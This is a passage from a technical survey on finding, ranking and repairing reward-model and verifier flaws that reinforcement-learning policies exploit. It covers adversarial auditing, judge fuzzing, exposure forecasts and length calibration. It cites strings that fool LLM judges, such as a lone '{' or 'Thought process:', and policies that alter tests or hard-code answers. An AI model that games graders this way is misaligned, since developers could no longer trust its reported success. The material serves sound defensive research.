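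Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the autoencoder into the reward model. Their design, SARM, discards the upper half of a language model and computes the reward directly from the features:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,z_i(x,y).$$

The difference between two answers is then $\sum_i w_i\,(z_i-z_i')$, where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the values of feature $i$ in the two answers, so a developer can list exactly which features caused it. For a language model with 4,096 activations, SARM has 65,536 features, and up to 192 can be active for each answer, so the list can be long. The method also requires training a new reward model, so a developer can't use it to explain an existing one.

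The labels can be less exact than the formula. GPT-4o labelled one SARM feature as calculations and programming, but two of the paper's three example passages end with a final answer in a box. The feature might respond to mathematical content, careful working or the box. If it responds only to mathematical content, it will be about equally active in every answer to the same mathematics question and will mostly cancel in the difference between answers. If it responds to the box, a policy could increase the feature's activation without calculating anything.

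### Checking a feature's label

A feature's label is a hypothesis that can be tested by writing new examples. The feature should be active in text that fits the label and inactive in similar text that doesn't. Riggs and Brinkmann found a feature for "No problem!" that activated only after someone had said "Thank you", so a label that mentioned only the reply would have been wrong. For a repeated-text feature, they tested several prompts and wordings. Switching the feature off had a large effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases and none on unrelated answers, as expected if the label is correct.

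The developer should also add the property that a feature's label describes to ordinary answers and see whether the reward changes. Some features seemed to represent film titles and famous names, but Riggs could not use names to change the reward as expected. He later suspected that the features responded to items in a list. Even a correct label may explain only part of an effect. Switching off the features for thanks and for conceding to the user lowered the reward, but it usually stayed above the reward for the answer without those phrases.

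One reader asked whether this method was better than reading high-scoring answers and editing them, which is how developers found length bias. Riggs replied that the features can show when an edit has accidentally changed something else, such as the final full stop. But he doubted that his version could find every important bias in a large dataset, and Wang and colleagues had less success with sparse autoencoders than with proposals from a language model. On this evidence, sparse autoencoders are more useful for checking a suspected proxy than for finding one.

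### Training a policy to find exploits

The methods so far examine answers that already exist or make small changes to them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* trains a policy, the Hacker, to find high-scoring answers for itself. A second model, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker maximises

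$$r(x,y)+\lambda\log A(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}},$$

so it gains by raising the reward without alerting the Auditor, and it pays a penalty for moving far from its starting point. The Auditor trains on the Hacker's latest answers and on earlier ones that it failed to detect.

Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers will be good, so the method needs a way to choose examples of exploitation. It compares each answer with a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. $G$ measures how far the Hacker's reward exceeds that of the preferred answer, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. $C$ measures whether the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred answer does, in the space of activations. The method treats an answer as exploitative if

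$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

is high. Suppose the rejected answer scores 0, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's answer 5, so $G$ is 1.5. If $C$ is 0.9, $S$ is only 0.15, but if $C$ is 0.2, $S$ is 1.2. An answer that is better in a way the preferred answer happened not to be could also get a high $S$, so a person should read some of these answers before calling them hacks.

After this contest, the researchers froze the Auditor and trained ordinary policies on the reward multiplied by $A^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ sets how severely the Auditor's doubts reduce it. They compared this with retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

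| | Starting policy | Original reward | Retrained reward model | Reward reduced by the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Rate of gaming code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The reductions came with little loss of usefulness. Helpfulness was 78.6 with the Auditor and 79.2 with the original reward, and the share of coding problems solved at the first attempt rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. However, the multiplication can raise the reward of an answer the Auditor flags, because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary and scores can be negative. When $\gamma$ is 1, for example, an answer with a score of −4 and an $A$ of 0.1 would receive −0.4. A developer should first shift the scores so that poor answers are near zero and none are negative.

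These results cover only three known kinds of hack, so they are weak evidence of how often the Hacker would find an unknown one. There is some evidence that hacking spreads between tasks. A Hacker trained only on code became 22.5% more sycophantic, though its training did not reward sycophancy. To name new proxies for the suspect list, a developer can use either of the language-model methods above to describe how the Hacker's answers differ from the starting policy's.

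### Attacking verifiers and environments

A verifier only accepts or rejects, so there is little variation in its scores to explain. The developer can instead use fuzzing, a standard software-testing method that submits large numbers of unusual inputs to a program. Here the inputs are wrong answers, and each one the verifier accepts is a candidate flaw. They should include answers with a small error, empty or incomplete answers, several conflicting answers, and answers that look correctly formatted but have the wrong content. An independent check must confirm that the accepted answers are really wrong, because a random change sometimes leaves an answer correct. The developer should also submit correct answers in unusual forms, because a fix that blocks exploits may reject those too.

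For a task in which an agent edits files and runs programs, the equivalent test is to instruct a capable agent to get the reward without doing the work. The developer groups the successful attempts by kind, such as altering the tests, finding a stored solution or making the grader fail, then repairs the environment and runs the agent again. The developer also records the share of environments that fail in each round. If the share stops falling, the repairs are probably too specific. Some apparent hacks will be shortcuts that the task's instructions allow, so people need to decide the unclear cases.

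Running such tests at scale takes a lot of compute. In *MiMo-V2.6*, each attempt at a training task used roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, and every round of repairs requires a new set of attempts.

### Choosing a method and deciding when to stop

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Common false alarm | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals from a language model | Scores | Rewriting and judging answers | The edit changed something else | Features that are absent from the sample or present in nearly all of it |
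| Search over tokens | Scores, or weights for longer strings | One score for each token | Text that no policy would write | Patterns that need full sentences |
| Sparse autoencoder | Weights | Training the network and checking labels | A wrong or vague label | Concepts that the network does not separate |
| Trained Hacker | Scores, and weights for an Auditor | A reinforcement learning run | A good answer of an unusual kind | Exploits that are hard to reach from the starting policy |
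| Fuzzing | The verifier | Many verifier runs and a check on accepted answers | A changed answer that is still correct | Flaws that no type of input was designed to trigger |
| Hack-seeking agent | The full environment | Long agent runs | A legitimate shortcut | Exploits beyond the agent's ability |

For most reward models and LLM judges, it is best to start with proposals from a language model, because they need the least access and come with a description that people can test. A trained Hacker is worth training when the main training run is much larger. Two dissimilar methods are better than two runs of the same one, and the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many proxies remain unfound. If one method confirms $n_1$ proxies, another confirms $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both sets, the estimated total is $n_1n_2/m$. For example, if $n_1 = 8$, $n_2 = 6$ and $m = 4$,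 the estimated total is 12. The two methods have found 10 different proxies, so about two remain. This assumes that the methods are independent, and if both tend to find the obvious proxies, the true number will be higher.

A reasonable rule for a reward model or judge is to stop searching when two consecutive searches with different methods confirm no new proxy with an effect above the limit the designers set in advance. The listed features should also explain nearly all the variance in scores that isn't noise. For example, if repeated grading shows that 80% of the variance is stable and the features explain only 50%, the search should continue.

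For verifiers and environments, the developer can set a required number of clean attempts, meaning attempts that produce no exploit. If $n$ independent attempts are all clean, the success rate of such attempts is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. After 300 clean attempts, the rate could still be 1%. Ruling out an exploit that succeeds once in 25,000 attempts, or about once per training step at Xiaomi's scale, would take about 75,000 clean attempts. That is feasible when fuzzing a fast verifier but rarely for long agent tasks, which therefore also need monitoring during training.

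### Adding a find to the suspect list

The entry for a confirmed proxy should include the same details as any other entry. For extra spaces, for example, the measure is the number of places with two or more spaces between words, and the expected effect is zero except in code, tables and poetry. The entry should also record which method found the proxy, how large the effect was, and the edited pairs that confirmed it, so that the developer can repeat the test after a repair.

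Designers need to decide which list some of the finds belong on. He et al. also summarised RM-Mistral-7B's preferences in general and found that it favoured breaking a procedure into ordered steps, which many designers would endorse. Quantified uncertainty could go on either list. A range from the user's data is useful but an invented confidence figure is not, so the entry should count only figures that neither the prompt nor a reliable source supports.

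The developer then repeats the regression on new responses, as after any revision of the lists. The coefficients of older entries may change, because they may have included part of the new proxy's effect.

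## Predicting which flaws training will exploit

By this stage a developer may have confirmed a dozen flaws in a reward but have time to repair only a few. Training will probably not exploit every flaw. A policy can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the pattern the flaw favors without being asked to, and the grader then rewards it.

A grader's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether training will exploit its flaws. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of programs and models that check mathematics answers, reports that one small judge accepted nonsense answers at high rates in direct tests, but the policy trained against it did not exploit it. A more accurate judge, which the researchers had fine-tuned from the first, was exploited during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) starts from this puzzle. To explain such cases, a developer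 has to measure the policy as well as the judge.

### Planted biases that went unexploited

Experiments with planted biases show the same thing under controlled conditions. Wang, Hao and colleagues call their environment CHERRL. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two tasks, instruction following and health advice, and planted one bias in each run, using the 0.5-point bonus described earlier. The four biases favoured particular words (such as "feel free" in health advice), warm closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed layout. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The table gives the step at which hacking set in, with an odds ratio in brackets:

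| Planted bias | Instruction following | Health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 (1.09) | 91 (0.91) |
| Warm phrases | Not exploited | 68 (1.02) |
| Fixed layout | 301 (0.86) | Not exploited |
| Self-praise | 478 (0.53) | 460 (0.57) |

Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the two unexploited features were too rare in their tasks for the policy to find in the time available. This explanation is plausible, but it has not been tested.

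The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful ones. Within each task, hacking began earlier for features with higher ratios. A feature that accompanies good answers becomes more common as training rewards those answers, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus. With only three exploited biases per task, the order of the ratios would match the order in which hacking began in both tasks by chance one time in 36.

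The size of the bonus also affected how soon hacking began. In health advice, the policy began hacking on particular words at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1. But a large bonus made little difference for a pattern that the policy had trouble producing. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed layout only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. In the instruction-following task, it took about 140 steps to go from using the layout in 20% of responses to using it in 30%, whatever the bonus.

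### Measuring exposure

For a grader that accepts or rejects answers, Lyu and colleagues combine two measurements. The false-positive rate is the share of cases in which the judge accepts a given wrong answer. The propensity is how often the starting policy produces that answer. Their product is the pattern's exposure, and multiplying it by the number of responses per step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits at the start of training:

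$$\text{rewarded exploits per step}=N\times \hat p_f\times \mathrm{FPR}_f,$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per step, $\hat p_f$ is the propensity of pattern $f$ and $\mathrm{FPR}_f$ is its false-positive rate. Lyu and colleagues usually quote exposure in these units.

A developer can audit the judge simply by submitting a fixed wrong answer to many different questions and counting how often the judge accepts it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) did this with ten trivial answers and found that GPT-4o accepted punctuation alone in up to 35% of cases. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports average false-positive rates for such answers of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Larger judges were not reliably better at rejecting these answers.

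Lyu and colleagues audited seven judges on 471 mathematics problems, using 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer. The answers included a lone "{", the word "True", the opening "Thought process:" with nothing after it, and a claim that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer. The researchers tested one exact string of each kind, because a string's false-positive rate could differ from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points. They gave each judge the prompt and settings it would have in training.

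To measure propensity, they sampled the starting policy 16 times on each of 250 problems, for a total of 4,000 responses, and used a program to detect the patterns. They never counted a response as an exploit if it contained real mathematical work or a boxed final answer.

Suppose training uses 256 responses per step. The policy produces pattern A in 2% of responses and the judge accepts it 61% of the time. It produces pattern B in 0.5% of responses and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The expected numbers of rewarded exploits are

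$$256\times 0.02\times 0.61=3.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 256\times 0.005\times 0.90=1.2.$$

At the start of training, the policy receives more than twice as many rewards for A as for B, although someone auditing the judge alone would rank B as the greater danger.

### The 36 training runs

Lyu and colleagues tested this forecast by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, another small open model, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge's verdict was the only reward. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, determined which answers were correct.

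Without intervention, the policy almost never produced the patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of them, so even a judge that accepted them all would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. To raise the propensities, the researchers fine-tuned the policy before reinforcement learning on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the strings from the audit. They trained three versions of the policy, and each string made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. This let them test the same judge on the same string at three different propensities.

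The researchers trained each of the three versions of the policy with each of four judges on each of two sets of problems, for 24 runs in total. They used nine more runs to test whether the results held for three other judges, and three as controls with no planted strings. Each run lasted 300 steps. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test responses that both used it and passed the judge despite being wrong rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

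The policies exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs. In all 12, they first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither.

A second measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern ranks above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is chance. On the 24 runs with the first four judges, the AUROC was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for the false-positive rate alone and 0.847 for propensity alone. The false-positive rate does almost as well as exposure, so an audit of the judge already separates most dangerous patterns from harmless ones. Propensity is more useful for predicting which of the dangerous patterns training will exploit first. Ranking by the judges' overall accuracy did worse than chance, at 0.379.

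The results may also explain why policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and the other judge in one. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the other judge, from which it was fine-tuned, accepted them on 13% and 37%.

Exposure also helped to predict timing. The policies exploited no pattern with a starting exposure below 1.92, and above that level the step $t$ at which exploitation set in was roughly

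$$t\approx 281\,x^{-1.03},$$

where $x$ is the exposure in rewarded responses per step. Pattern A, at 3.1, should set in around step 88. The winning patterns collected between 234 and 804 rewards before this point, which fits the idea that a policy needs a roughly similar number of rewards to adopt any of them.

The evidence that raising propensity causes exploitation is weaker. Among the runs with the first four judges, the policies exploited none of 112 combinations of run and pattern at the lowest share, two at the middle and seven at the highest. This trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). All three runs with planted strings led to exploitation, while none of the three matching controls did.

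### Predictions recorded before training

Planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than an ordinary dataset would contain. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns at a time, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern and either false-positive rate or propensity predicted the other, and they recorded their predictions before training.

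Two of these runs closely match the worked example. In about 2.1% of responses, the policy claimed that advanced algorithms had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted this 61% of the time. In 0.4% to 0.6% of responses, it asserted that the answer was provable without proving it, and the judge accepted this 90% of the time. The claim about algorithms took hold first in both runs, at steps 60 and 50. Exposure predicted the right pattern in all six runs, and each onset fell within the predicted range, though before its centre.

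The researchers trained a policy only when one pattern was a clear favourite, with at least 1.3 times the exposure of the next. They had dropped an earlier pair because repeated resampling did not give a stable favourite.

Four more runs each repeated one of the main runs, with a rule rejecting one pattern to imitate a repair. Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four, and false-positive rate in none. Rejecting the pattern with the highest false-positive rate left the outcome unchanged in two runs. Rejecting the pattern that was originally exploited moved exploitation to another pattern and delayed it by only 10 or 20 steps.

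### Why hard prompts mattered

All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Exploitation did not occur on easy problems, which the policy had solved five to seven times, even with exposures as high as 9.4. The judges accepted the exploits about equally often in both sets, so the difference must come from how strongly each reward reinforced them.

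From each reward, GRPO subtracts the average for the group of responses to the same prompt, then divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces the response. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight, the advantage of an accepted response is

$$A=\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{7}\,q(1-q)}}=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

$A$ is 1.87 at 20% acceptance, which is typical of the hard problems, and 0.69 at 65%, which is typical of the easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore counts almost three times as much on a hard problem, where few answers are correct.

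Rejected exploits also matter, because training makes them less likely. A pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. Apart from a constant factor, its expected push is

$$\hat p_f\,\frac{\mathrm{FPR}_f-q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}},$$

where $q_0$ is the share of all the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. For the two patterns in the worked example, this gives:

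| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 2% | 0.5% |
| False-positive rate | 61% | 90% |
| Rewarded exploits per step | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Expected push at 20% acceptance | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| Expected push at 65% acceptance | −0.002 | 0.003 |

On hard problems, A still leads. On easy problems, training would slowly suppress A, because an ordinary answer is more likely to pass. This score had an AUROC of 0.993 on the 24 runs, compared with 0.974 for exposure. It also helps explain why the prediction failed when one pattern was blocked. The judge accepted the pattern expected to win only 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for all responses, and that pattern never took hold. Lyu and colleagues treated the score as a secondary analysis, but it needs only one extra measurement and has no parameters to fit, so a developer should calculate it as well.

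Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that gives independent support, in which Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept any arithmetic answer that contained a chosen trigger. Under an accurate checker, 85.6% of answers were correct. That share fell to 0.6% when the trigger was "python" and levelled off at 64.3% when it was the opening "Certainly". A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because its advantage over ordinary answers was too small. The harm increased with the product of the trigger's starting frequency and its advantage.

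Developers can adapt the same calculation to a reward model or a judge that gives graded scores. They replace $\mathrm{FPR}_f-q_0$ with the average amount by which responses with the pattern outscore others to the same prompt, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. This fits the CHERRL results, since a feature that tends to appear in poor answers needs a larger bonus for those answers to outscore others.

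With graded scores, however, easy prompts are not safe. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), an AI company trained a model with 1 billion parameters to write short texts that met up to nine formal requirements. A hidden part of the reward paid for the word "silver". The word reached half of all responses after these numbers of steps:

| How the visible part of the reward worked | Steps |
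|---|---|
| All requirements had to be met, which the model almost never managed | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement counted, which it always met | 47 |
| Any one requirement was enough, which it always met | 51 |
| Average over all requirements, which improved gradually | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements, which improved gradually | 77 |

Hacking was slowest when the model could still improve at the real task. The two studies probably differ because they combine rewards differently. With an accept-or-reject judge, a correct answer to an easy question already earns the full reward, so an exploit can't add to it. When the grader adds a bonus to a score, a perfect response can still gain from the bonus, and if all the responses are perfect, the bonus is the only difference left for training to reinforce.

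The effect of difficulty in the main runs is also uncertain because the hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, and Lyu and colleagues did not train on sets drawn from only one. However, they did find the same gap in acceptance rates within a single collection.

### Patterns that take over later

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it does not predict what happens after the first exploit spreads. In three of the four runs where exposure and false-positive rate pointed to different patterns at low shares, the second of the two patterns took hold 10 to 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end of training. The second pattern's exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46, lower than that of any pattern that took hold first.

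The formula for the expected push explains the change. At the start, a pattern's acceptance rate has to exceed that of ordinary answers, perhaps 20%. Once pattern A fills most of each group, the average rises towards 61%. Training then reinforces pattern A very little, but pattern B's rate of 90% is still well above the average, so B can replace A if the policy still produces it. In one run the policy had stopped producing B, and A remained.

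A developer therefore needs to rank patterns by both expected push and false-positive rate. The pattern with the greatest expected push is the most urgent, but the policy may later exploit any pattern with a higher false-positive rate. Policies can also reach patterns outside the audit, which covered 14 known kinds of answer to one type of problem in these experiments. The 12 first exploits came from only three starting policies, all versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model.

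False-positive rates can also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. It accepted more wrong answers as they became more convincing, so a rate measured on the starting policy's mistakes may underestimate the rate after training.

### Patterns too rare to count

If none of 4,000 sampled responses contains a pattern, its propensity is below about 0.075% with 95% confidence. At 256 responses per step, a judge could then reward an average of at most 0.19 responses per step for containing it. That may seem low enough to ignore, since it is about a tenth of 1.92, the lowest starting exposure of any pattern that took hold in Lyu and colleagues' main runs.

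Prime Intellect's experiments show why that level is not a general safety limit. In a second set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for one chosen word:

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
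| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

With 128 stories per step, "Tuesday" began with about 0.2 rewarded responses per step, almost the same as the upper limit calculated above. Yet it had reached 47.7% of stories by step 100 and was still rising. This may be partly because the learning rate in these runs was 100 times that of Lyu and colleagues. Batch size also matters, because the policy will find more exploits in a larger batch, but each one has less influence on the update. A developer can use exposure to rank patterns but should set any cut-off from runs with similar settings.

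Propensity also depends on how the developer prepared the policy. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found that hacking returned during reinforcement learning even when only 1% of the fine-tuning data were hacking examples. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models learned to hack coding problems very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. When Prime Intellect told its model not to write about metals, the model began hacking with "silver" earlier, at step 41 instead of step 64. The sample should therefore come from the exact policy version and prompts that training will use.

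For exploits too rare to sample directly, EleutherAI tried importance sampling. The researchers made exploits more common artificially and then corrected for having done so. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits and had it write reasoning that led to them. They then gave the original model the first few words of that reasoning and let it finish. If $y_i$ is one of $m$ such openings, the estimated exploit rate for a problem is

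$$\hat p=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}.$$

Here $E_i$ is 1 if the attempt ended in an exploit and 0 otherwise, $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the original model would write the opening, and $q(y_i)$ is the probability that the fine-tuned copy would write it. An opening that the original model would rarely write receives little weight.

These estimates were far too low when exploits were rare. At the earliest point in fine-tuning, the method gave a rate of 3 in a billion, while direct sampling found about 3 in 10,000. The openings all led towards deliberate cheating, but most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code. At one early checkpoint, the reasoning behind 35 of 56 exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". A low estimate from this method is therefore not evidence that the model cannot find an exploit.

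The trend in the estimates was more useful. Over the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated the six cases in which a model later exploited a flaw more than 10% of the time from ten in which it did not. But EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning on exploits, not reinforcement learning, and most of the negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data. The researchers consider this test too easy. Measuring a trend also requires several checkpoints, so it can help monitor training but can't predict exploits before training starts.

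### Forecasting when hacking will take over

Developers may also want to know how long they can train before hacking dominates, and how this depends on the training recipe (the starting policy, the order of the prompts and settings such as the learning rate). Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this in *SimHack* with 325 training runs on programming problems, covering 33 recipes and two sizes of Qwen3 model. The policy could pass by writing its own version of the function that tested the code in most runs, and by hard-coding the answers to examples in the prompt in the others.

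SimHack simulates training without running the model. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities that a response will be correct, a hack or something else. At each step it draws a batch of outcomes from these probabilities and updates them:

$$S_{t+1}\;\propto\;\alpha(B_t)\odot S_t+\beta(B_t).$$

$S_t$ holds the probabilities for each prompt at step $t$, $B_t$ holds the sampled outcomes, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The term $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens behaviour that is already present. The term $\beta$ adds new tendencies, so a successful hack on one prompt can make hacking more likely on others. The actual program applies the update to log-odds, which keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1, and uses a smoothing term to spread each update over several steps.

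Deng and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to ten complete runs of the smaller, 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then forecast eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model, running each simulation 100 times because identical training runs can go differently. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the responses were hacks. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85.

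As a comparison, the researchers used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of five others. The average error was 23.5% and the rank correlation was 0.67, which mostly reflects how much onset varies between identical runs. One recipe, with a low learning rate, had zero error under both methods, probably because hacking never reached half the responses and the researchers recorded the onset in such runs as the final step. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error would be 12.9%.

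The main drawback is the need for reference runs from the same environment and set of prompts. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model, so they would save compute once a developer wanted to compare three or more recipes. SimHack also needs starting probabilities for every prompt. In the larger set of experiments, these came from 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, about a million in all, or as many as 17 average training runs produced. A developer would want to test whether a smaller sample works almost as well.

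The forecasts can be useful when several runs are planned. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four orderings of the training problems. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings, and the share of correct solutions without hacking was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

### Comparing patterns and comparing recipes

Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher initial hacking rate did not necessarily reach onset sooner. This need not conflict with the results on exposure, because the two studies compare different things. Lyu and colleagues ranked patterns within one run. Those patterns share a policy, a learning rate and a set of prompts, so they differ mainly in how often each appears and how often the judge accepts it. Deng and colleagues ranked recipes, which differ in the settings that a single run holds constant.

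All eight recipes in the main test began with the same 4-billion-parameter policy, so their initial hacking rate was identical and could not have been used to rank them by when hacking would begin. The timing differed because the recipes used different learning rates, problem orders and numbers of responses per prompt. Hacking began earlier with more responses per prompt, as one would expect if the policy has to find a rare exploit before training can reinforce it.

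The initial hacking rate also measures only propensity. In the runs with visible examples, faulty programs that happened to pass those examples were fairly common at the start and blatant hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate. A developer who looked only at starting frequencies would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

For a single planned run, the developer should measure the propensity and false-positive rate of each confirmed flaw and rank the flaws by expected push. To choose between recipes, they also need reference runs, which they can do with a smaller model. Without reference runs, they should pay particular attention to the order of the prompts. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the common practice of starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end,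 when the policy has already found an exploit and few correct answers compete with it.

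## Acting on a finding and testing again

When a scan shows that a suspected proxy explains part of the reward, the developer can repair the reward, change the prompts, or train on the reward as it is. The choice depends mainly on where the flaw came from and how likely training is to exploit it.

Subtracting the suspected feature's effect from the scores is the quickest repair, because it leaves the reward model unchanged. It suits features that a program can measure, such as length. If the bias came from the preference data, retraining the reward model on different pairs addresses the cause. In experiments by He and colleagues, pairs aimed at known biases helped more than the same amount of ordinary data. Removing a probe direction from the reward model's activations takes less compute than retraining, but it failed when the bias was toward agreeing with the user.

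For a rubric reward, the developer can change the judge or the criteria. A stronger judge reduced exploitation in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments but could not make up for what the rubric left out. A rule that rejects one known exploit is a weaker fix because the policy may soon learn another, as happened in some of Lyu and colleagues' runs.

Removing prompts makes sense when only some tasks have the flaw, such as coding problems with faulty tests. Removing hard prompts has a bigger downside. With an accept-or-reject judge, these prompts carry the greatest risk of exploitation, but the policy also has the most to learn from them.

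The developer may instead conclude that the feature belongs on the endorsed list. The evidence for this has to come from outside the reward, for example from experts who prefer answers with the feature when correctness and coverage are equal. The original verdict stays on record, and the developer must test the new list on fresh responses.

Training with the flaw in place is reasonable if the flaw's exposure is low and the team can count the pattern during training. The team should decide in advance how frequent the pattern must become for it to stop the run. It also has to check often, since a rare pattern can spread within a few dozen steps.

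### Subtracting the effect of length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct scores after the reward model has produced them. They treat each score as the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on one measurable feature, here the length $c(x)$ of the response. They then estimate the average score $\hat m$ at each length and subtract it:

$$r_{\text{cal}}(x)=r(x)-\hat m\big(c(x)\big).$$

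The estimate comes from local regression, which works as follows:

1. Score a sample of responses and record their lengths.
2. For the length of interest, take a fixed fraction of the sample with the closest lengths, and give the closest ones the most weight.
3. Fit a straight line to those scores and read off its value at that length.
4. Repeat the fit with less weight on scores far from the line, so that a few unusual responses do not distort it.

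Because the line is local, the correction can follow an effect that levels off or reverses. A fixed penalty per word can't.

In an invented example, each additional 100 words adds 0.3 points of bias. Longer answers in the sample are also better on average, by 0.2 points per 100 words. The average score therefore rises by 0.5 points per 100 words, and the regression subtracts all of this increase, including the 0.2 points that reflect better answers.

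| | Short answer | Long, thorough answer | Long, padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| True quality | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Original score | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Average score at that length | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Calibrated score | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.7 |

The original scores wrongly place the padded answer above the short one. Calibration corrects this but wrongly places the short answer above the thorough one. The thorough answer was better for the same reason long answers were generally better, and calibration removed that advantage along with the bias.

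Huang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the average difference in true quality between two responses is zero, whatever their lengths. A developer who doubts this assumption can use paired edits to estimate the bias separately. Here, padding would add 0.3 points per 100 words, which is 60% of the slope. Subtracting only 60% of the average score at each length gives 0.5, 1.0 and 0.3, which restores the correct order. Huang and colleagues found that varying such a factor adjusts the strength of the correction smoothly.

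On RewardBench, local regression reduced the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.29 to 0.02. Combined with a fixed length penalty, it raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. Huang and colleagues also scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained two language models with DPO on the best and worst answers. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, using corrected scores raised the win rate by about 9.5 points for the Llama model and 7 for the Gemma model.

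That win rate includes an adjustment for length, so it does not fully test whether the correction removed useful detail. The policies also learned from a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, answers may drift to lengths that were rare in the sample, where the fitted curve is least reliable.

Lamparth and colleagues tested the correction again on five reward models by selecting the best of several answers to each prompt. Across all AlpacaEval answers, the average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models ended with negative correlations, three of them stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K, all five models ended with positive correlations. The effect on quality was mixed, with the length-controlled win rate falling in two cases and rising in two others. GSM8K accuracy fell by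 3.6 points in one case.

This probably happens because the curve also picks up differences between prompts. On mathematics questions, these differences can make the curve slope downwards, and subtracting it then gives longer answers to the same question a bonus. A developer preparing a reward for training should therefore centre the scores and lengths by prompt before fitting the curve, as in the regression.

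### Reweighting the preference data

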